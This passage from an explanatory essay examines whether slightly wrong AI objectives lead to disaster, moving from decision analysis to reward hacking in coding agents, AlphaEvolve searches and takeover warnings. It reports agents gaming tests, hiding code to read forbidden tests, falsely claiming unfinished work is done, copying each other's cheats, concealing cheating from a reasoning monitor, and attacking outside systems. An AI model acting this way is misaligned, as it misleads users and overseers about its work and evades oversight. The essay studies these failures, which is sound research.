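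McClelland's curved frontiers may explain why a weight of 5% would be enough even though a weight of zero would be a disaster. Here the trade-off is between preferences and pleasure instead of rent and light. The table shows how far the system satisfies people's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weight on preferences | Harsh trade-off (a = 1.1) | Moderate (a = 2) | Very mild (a = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
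| 50% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The hopeful argument works well when the trade-off is very mild, since even a weight of 1% preserves about half of what people could have. When the trade-off is moderate, a weight of 5% is hardly better than none, and when it is harsh, even 20% isn't enough. So having every attribute on the list protects the future only if the system can satisfy one value without giving up much of another.

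The argument also assumes that the attributes on the list are the right ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this. They consider an AI with billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and suppose it devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to this one. Forethought estimates that about 10²² stars are within reach, so a billionth would still be ten trillion stars. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard the loss of the rest as a tragedy, and they doubt that people would get even this much.

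Their reason is that a preference of this kind can mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences might also interfere, much as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agony. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes partly loading human values into a machine from loading them fully with a low weight. This is a good objection to assuming that any trace of human values is enough, but the examples aren't evidence that a trained system would misunderstand what people want this badly.

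### What counts as slightly wrong?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the broad lesson people tend to take from Yudkowsky's work is that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. Yudkowsky's concern extends to errors other than omissions. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, he claims that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

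Bytes are a strange measure of how wrong a set of values is, however. Changing one byte in a formula might change a weight from 0.2 to 0.3, or it might turn a plus sign into a minus sign. But developers often round off all the numbers in a trained network to save memory, and its behaviour usually changes little. Whether values are fragile therefore depends on which errors we have in mind and on what the system does with its values, since a quantilizer and a maximizer with the same faulty utility function can produce very different results.

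Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument from extremal Goodhart as follows. Extreme optimization searches far beyond the familiar options, where the correlation between the true utility function and the slightly wrong one breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function is then no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which would be worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The results on best-of-N selection partly explain this by showing how much the outcome depends on the tail of the errors.

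How extreme the optimization must be before a difference in values matters also depends on how large the difference is. A system that wants only paperclips will produce little of human value even under weak optimization. But a system whose ideas of honesty and helpfulness are only a little odd will behave much like a properly designed one in ordinary situations, and only very unusual options will reveal the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face such options constantly. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this to food, since almost everything people eat today would have been extreme to their distant ancestors.

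The same reasoning applies to differences between people. If any slight difference in values were enough to ruin a strongly optimized future, everyone should expect everyone else's ideal future to be almost worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree on much in daily life. But Carlsmith points out that at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss or simulated experiences, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

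Carlsmith rejects the conclusion that one can trust nobody but oneself. He thinks many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. If that's right, some differences in values must be tolerable even under extreme optimization. The AI researcher Katja Grace draws a similar conclusion in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that human values already cover a region, so putting an AI with values in that region in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge. Neither argument establishes how large the region of tolerable values is.

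Forethought gives a reason to think it is small, at least for someone who wants most of what the future could offer. Forethought asks whether a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace would be worth at least half as much as the best future humanity could realistically achieve. It would not be if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, because even a perfect society spread across our galaxy would use only one of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

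Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily help. Suppose this utopia, around a single star, gets halfway to the limit on good things, and harms count separately on a scale of the same size. One star's worth of harm would then cancel half the value of an otherwise almost perfect civilization around 10²² stars. Subtracting harms from goods before applying the limit avoids this result but has another strange consequence. If vast amounts of good and harm exactly cancel out, adding one small utopia can turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one.

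These losses, like Neth's ideal proxy loss, are measured against the best possible future. A future could be worth less than half of the best one and still be far better than the present, whereas Yudkowsky predicts a future with almost no value. Many people would reject one consequence of Forethought's view. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best future, then a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. Anyone who would refuse that gamble must think the utopia is worth at least 60% of the best future.

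### Would learned values leave something out?

Grace's main objection to the boredom example is that it sets a whole component of human values to zero, so we learn little from it about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. But a network that learns to generate faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose.

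This is a strong objection to treating a handwritten list as a model of modern AI. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* also defines the related problem of complexity for an AI that learns nothing more from humans once its makers have finished it. The makers of such an AI would have to supply a great deal of information about human values themselves. A system that learns from human text and judgements can get much of that information from the data.

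However, generating a typical face is easier than finding the image that a network scores highest as a face. A generator is trained to produce images like those it has seen, whereas maximizing a score can lead to images unlike any of them. When researchers adjust an image to make a network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, with no other constraint, they usually get noise and strange patterns. Something similar happened with the reward models that ranked most answers sensibly but gave bad ones the highest scores. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate people than about systems that maximize a learned score.

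Errors in generated faces also do less harm. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, which was harmless. A rare failure matters much more if a system is choosing the future of the world, or if its search tends to select such failures.

Learning from data can also produce something close to an omission. Suppose a system estimates the weights in a weighted sum from n human judgements. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the typical error in a weight is

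σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the random variation in the judgements and s is the standard deviation of the attribute among the training examples. With 10,000 judgements and a σ of 10 points, the typical error is 0.005 for an attribute whose standard deviation is 20, but 1 for an attribute whose standard deviation is 0.1. If both attributes could later vary by 1,000 points, an error of typical size could cost up to 5 points for the first and up to 1,000 for the second. And if an attribute never varies in the training examples, like the safety of the boilers in the first three flats, the judgements contain no information about its weight.

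Boredom probably isn't such an attribute. Nobody has lived the same day a million times, but people have written a great deal about how dreadful it would be. Learned values seem more likely to go wrong on questions that people have hardly considered or disagree about. Forethought's examples include how to treat digital minds and who should own resources in other solar systems. More data from present-day people might not settle these questions.

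A system could also learn exactly what people value and still pursue something else. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its designers' goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything. If developers can avoid this, Grace thinks the remaining difference between the system's values and ours could be very small. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less optimistic, because good behaviour in training is little evidence of what a system would do once it had far more options.

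They do agree that nobody needs to list every human desire and give it a weight. In principle, developers could build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser and knew more. Forgetting to mention boredom would then do no harm, because the AI could find out that people dislike repetition. But the AI would still need to correctly identify who counts as "people" and what counts as their wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current training methods are too crude to instil such a goal reliably, and that it matters even more for the AI to let people correct it when they discover a mistake.

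## Which situation are advanced AI agents in?

A superintelligence that decided the future of the world would meet every condition for disaster. The AI systems of 2026 meet only some of them, and which ones they meet depends largely on the task. For example, the same language model can rank three flats for a tenant, write code until it passes a set of tests, or generate thousands of candidates for a program to score.

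| | Assistant that ranks given options | Coding agent judged by tests | Search system with a scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The user's priorities, as the model understands them | Passing the tests | The program's score |
| Neglected attributes | Whatever the user forgot to mention | Correct results on untested inputs, honest methods | Requirements that the program checks loosely or not at all |
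| How far they can fall | To the worst level on the list | To useless code, or further if the agent can reach other systems | To a worthless result, which people can often throw away |
| Candidates compared | About 3 to 10 | Few at each step, but the steps can form a vast number of plans | Thousands of programs, sometimes billions of objects |

### Ranking a handful of options

An assistant that ranks three flats is in much the same position as the tenant's friend. It may misjudge how much the tenant cares about light, but the range of each attribute across the listed flats limits the loss. The tenant drew up the list, so the assistant can't widen those ranges.

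Short lists also give some protection against rare dangers. In the earlier example where one flat in 10,000 has a dangerous boiler, an assistant that chooses among five random flats will pick a dangerous one 0.05% of the time. That is a small risk for one tenant, but if a million tenants use the assistant, about 500 will get a dangerous flat, compared with about 100 if they all picked at random.

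Self-driving cars do a faster version of the same task. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes how the car's planner repeatedly chooses among candidate paths by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of their research is aimed at finding ranges of weights that work reliably in different driving conditions, which is in effect a search for a flat maximum. They will probably find one more easily for comfort and energy use than for safety, because the worst candidate path may end in a fatal crash.

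Language models have no such list of weights. Wang argues that a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a person making that decision would write, rather than weighing the two cities. Developers settled the trade-offs earlier, when they combined several goals into a single reward for training. Wang's argument is philosophical and has no experiments behind it, and a model could predict a decision by doing something much like weighing. But the argument does point to a practical problem, since users can't look up the model's weights and compare them with their own.

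Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. For the three flats, suppose three models give rent weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and split the remaining weight between commute and light in the tenant's ratio of three to two. All three rank flat C last, but the first ranks B above A and the other two rank A above B, so the assistant would tell the tenant that the choice between A and B is hard. Even if it picked one itself, it would lose at most 6.8 points under any of the three sets of weights. The method can't detect an attribute that all the models leave out.

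An assistant that looks for flats itself, instead of ranking the tenant's list, may compare thousands of advertisements. It is then closer to a search system, although the tenant still sees only a short list of recommendations.

### Code that only has to pass

A coding agent usually works until its program passes a set of automated tests. An honest solution will pass, but so will an exploit, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The agent has little to gain from an exploit when an honest solution is easy to find, but it faces a trade-off between solving the task honestly and passing the tests when one is hard to find.

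Suppose each attempt finds an exploit with probability 1% and an honest solution with probability p, and the agent keeps trying until something passes. The share of passing programs that are exploits is then

0.01 / (0.01 + p)

When p falls from 50% to 0.1%, the share of passing programs that are exploits rises from 2% to 91%, even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat. If a test is so faulty that no correct program can pass it, every program that passes is an exploit.

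The evidence broadly fits this pattern. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) reports that in a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Rogero also describes models that looked for another way to cheat after developers blocked the first.

Such cheating can make it difficult to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission that would reveal the tests it was not supposed to see. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR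 counted the attempts to cheat:

| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The proxy, which counts a pass by any means, gives a result at least 24 times as high as the stricter standard does. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. One reason for caution is that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot.

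It isn't always clear that an exploit causes a loss. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at problems from existing software projects. Another model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the results a poor measure of ability, but a developer who only wants a bug fixed might be happy with it. The problem is more serious when agents tell users that unfinished work is finished, or weaken the checks on their work. Transluce, a research organization, found high rates of both in transcripts of real coding sessions and rated nearly 2% as severe.

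### When agents see each other's work

Agents increasingly work in teams, which gives exploits a way to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

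When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence telling agents how work gets accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

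Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Sharing work therefore strengthens selection. If each agent has a 7% chance of finding an exploit independently, a team of 16 will find at least one 69% of the time, and everyone else can then see it in the record.

Catching a cheat only partly protected against copying. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an accepted cheat looks like permission, and even a rejected one shows them a method that passes the faulty test.

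Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over the next four rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

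These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where a correct program can usually pass, but they show that the same proxy affects models differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. This may not hold for other Claude models. In a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5.

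### Ten choices at each of thirty steps

An agent that chooses one of ten actions at each of 30 steps has 10³⁰ possible plans, even though each step offers no more options than a list of ten flats. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all.

No agent compares 10³⁰ plans, so this number measures how many options there are, not how strongly the agent selects among them. Selection can still be very strong when an agent chooses step by step. Suppose a model drafts ten actions at each step and a scoring program keeps the best one. By the formula for best-of-N selection, each step adds 1.4 to the KL distance from the model's usual behaviour, so 30 steps add 42. The system drafts only 300 actions in total, whereas it would need to draft about 5 × 10¹⁸ complete plans to move as far by keeping the best plan.

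This comparison measures how far the behaviour moves, and a large move isn't necessarily harmful. If each score mostly reflects real progress, the result may be an excellent plan. But if the scores share a fault, such as giving credit for passing tests by any means, that fault can mislead the agent for 30 steps in a row.

A long plan can also widen the ranges of attributes. An agent may be unable to do much harm with one action, but it might get a password in one step and use it to change the tests in the next. The code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in an intermediate submission was useful only for what it would reveal for later steps. A reviewer who checks each action separately might not see the purpose of an early action.

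### Selection before the first answer

The other complication is that even a model that gives a single answer may already carry the effects of heavy selection, because reinforcement learning may have trained it on an enormous number of scored attempts.

Suppose an untrained model uses some exploit once in 10,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds that it does. After 14 rounds, it uses the exploit 62% of the time. If the exploit always scores highest, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers from the untrained model would select an exploit 63% of the time. A developer who avoids such best-of-N selection because of its risks may therefore face the same risk from a trained model's first answer.

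Rogero describes a harmless case. OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins, so models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used these models' answers to train other models, and several versions of ChatGPT seemed obsessed with goblins. This happened without anyone writing goblins into an objective and without any model comparing thousands of answers while talking to a user.

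There is also evidence that training can strengthen a model's tendency to pursue the score itself. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Rogero summarizes, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, the model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training progressed.

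Better monitoring doesn't always solve this. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model read an agent's reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong optimization kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention. The new proxy penalized visible cheating but neglected honesty about cheating.

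This kind of training is probably strongest where computers can grade the work. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically. Programming tests and mathematical proofs differ greatly, though, in how much they leave unchecked.

### Searching with a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an example of a large search. A person writes a program that scores candidate solutions, and a language model repeatedly edits the better candidates to produce new ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

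The candidates were often search programs themselves. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and might try millions. A run could use thousands of these programs and so try billions of objects. If the scoring program had a flaw that affected one object in a million, the search might come across it thousands of times.

Georgiev and colleagues did observe what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that scoring programs often can't check a requirement everywhere and check it at selected points instead. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

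f(x) = −10 × sin²(100πx)

is zero at every tested point but falls to −10 halfway between them. Replacing 10 with a million makes the violation 100,000 times as large without changing the test results. The proxy puts no limit at all on how far the neglected attribute can fall.

Other uses of AlphaEvolve have had similar problems. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), some apparently perfect scores came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), one run tried about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that read a language model's internal activity. When researchers checked such runs on separate data, the results were worse than the scores the search had optimized. The optimizer's curse makes some shortfall inevitable. Even if all 2,500 designs were equally good, the highest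 score would exceed the average by about 3.5 standard deviations of the measurement error.

These failures often do little harm because a mathematician can reject a bad construction and repair the scoring program. They could do much more harm if a company used the result without another check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling and computer hardware design among AlphaEvolve's applications. A schedule that scores well on ordinary days might fail under an unusual load, which would affect many people.

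### When a large search is safe

A large search is much less dangerous if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. If a share p of the candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Right candidates | f = 1 in 20 | f = 1 in a million | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | over 99.99% | 100% |
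| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.1% | 100% |

Even if f is one in a million, nearly every accepted answer is wrong when only one candidate in a billion is right. If f is zero, a longer search only makes the system more likely to find a right answer.

Machine-checked proofs come close to this ideal. A proof in Lean has to establish the stated theorem in every case, so there are no untested points where it could fail. The objective ignores whether the proof is elegant or easy to understand, but neither affects whether the theorem is true. For someone who only wants to know that, the objective is practically complete, provided the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

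Georgiev and colleagues combined both kinds of check. They looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a type of geometry with finitely many points for each prime number. AlphaEvolve scored its constructions on many large primes. For one three-dimensional construction, the AI system Deep Think derived a proof and a formula for the construction's size, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof extended the result from the tested primes to infinitely many primes. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

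A system can try almost anything if a correct checker tests its results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes this point about AlphaEvolve but adds that mathematicians still have to make sure the score reflects the mathematics they care about. Many other goals have no such checker. For example, nobody can prove in Lean that a tenant will like a flat or that a new policy is fair.

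### Do today's agents behave like extreme optimizers?

There is a good case that advanced AI agents mostly don't push a utility function to an extreme. Language models learn from human text, and developers often penalize behaviour that departs too far from that of an earlier version of the model. According to Wang, even a model that acts as an agent works by predicting text and doesn't optimize over real options. It has no explicit utility function to maximize.

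The exploits also tend to be ones that a student or an employee under pressure might try, such as copying answers, hard-coding test results and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Vaid's agents were usually honest when they worked alone, and they imitated a group much as people do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. But it added that it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them.

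The lack of an explicit utility function is weaker protection than it seems. The models that talked about goblins did so without a formula for goblins, because training had already selected the behaviour and they only had to repeat it. Behaviour that is familiar from people can still be harmful. People break into computers, and according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

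Growing capability changes several conditions at once. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. As agents take on longer tasks, their option sets grow quickly. With ten options at each step, doubling a plan from 30 steps to 60 raises the number of possible plans from 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰. Long plans, whether useful or harmful, also become more likely to work. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step plan only 21% of the time, but at 99% it succeeds 74% of the time.

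The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero reports that Cursor generally found more cheating by more capable models, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, the set of problems with faulty tests that Vaid used, showed a similar pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. A third benchmark, SpecBench, showed less cheating by more capable models. As models improve, they find both honest solutions and exploits more easily. Even if exploits become rarer, each may do more harm, because people give more capable agents longer tasks and access to more systems.

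The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training models on human preferences, thinks this could end very badly and soon. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, both warned about the problem of aligning AI with human aims and about how fast time is running out to make AI safe.

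*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, as calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". He doesn't think better tests will be enough. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he expects better graders and fixes for exploits to help for only the next few generations of models, and that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

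The experiments on coding agents confirm that exploits are a real problem, but they don't show whether a takeover is likely within three years. That also depends on whether agents become able to carry out very long plans against human resistance, and on whether their goals lead them to try. Most failures of scoring programs do little harm because people can notice the problem, discard the result and correct the proxy. People would lose that remedy if agents could carry out such plans and tried to.

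### Which tasks call for which expectation

The decision analysts' result is a good guide for ranking a few acceptable options. Users can usually tolerate somewhat wrong weights, though they should look for missing attributes and for any option with a very bad worst case. It is still worth asking about the weights if two options trade off sharply, as the Denver bullets did.

For ordinary coding tasks with sound tests, an honest solution is often the easiest way to pass, and errors in the proxy may do little harm. But when the task is very hard or the tests are faulty, most of the programs that pass may be exploits. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which makes exploits harder for the agent to find. Limiting an agent's access to other systems limits how far neglected attributes can fall.

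Large searches with loose scoring programs should regularly produce exploits. This is tolerable in mathematics when somebody checks the result before relying on it, but it is dangerous when the result goes straight into use. If a proof checker scores the results and the problem is stated correctly, there is little reason to limit the search for fear of errors in the objective.

Russell's warning applies most directly to long tasks with no reliable check, such as running a business with access to money, computers and other agents. In these tasks, the agent can choose from a vast number of plans, its training may have favoured exploits that nobody has noticed, and the attributes left out of its objective can fall a long way before anyone intervenes.
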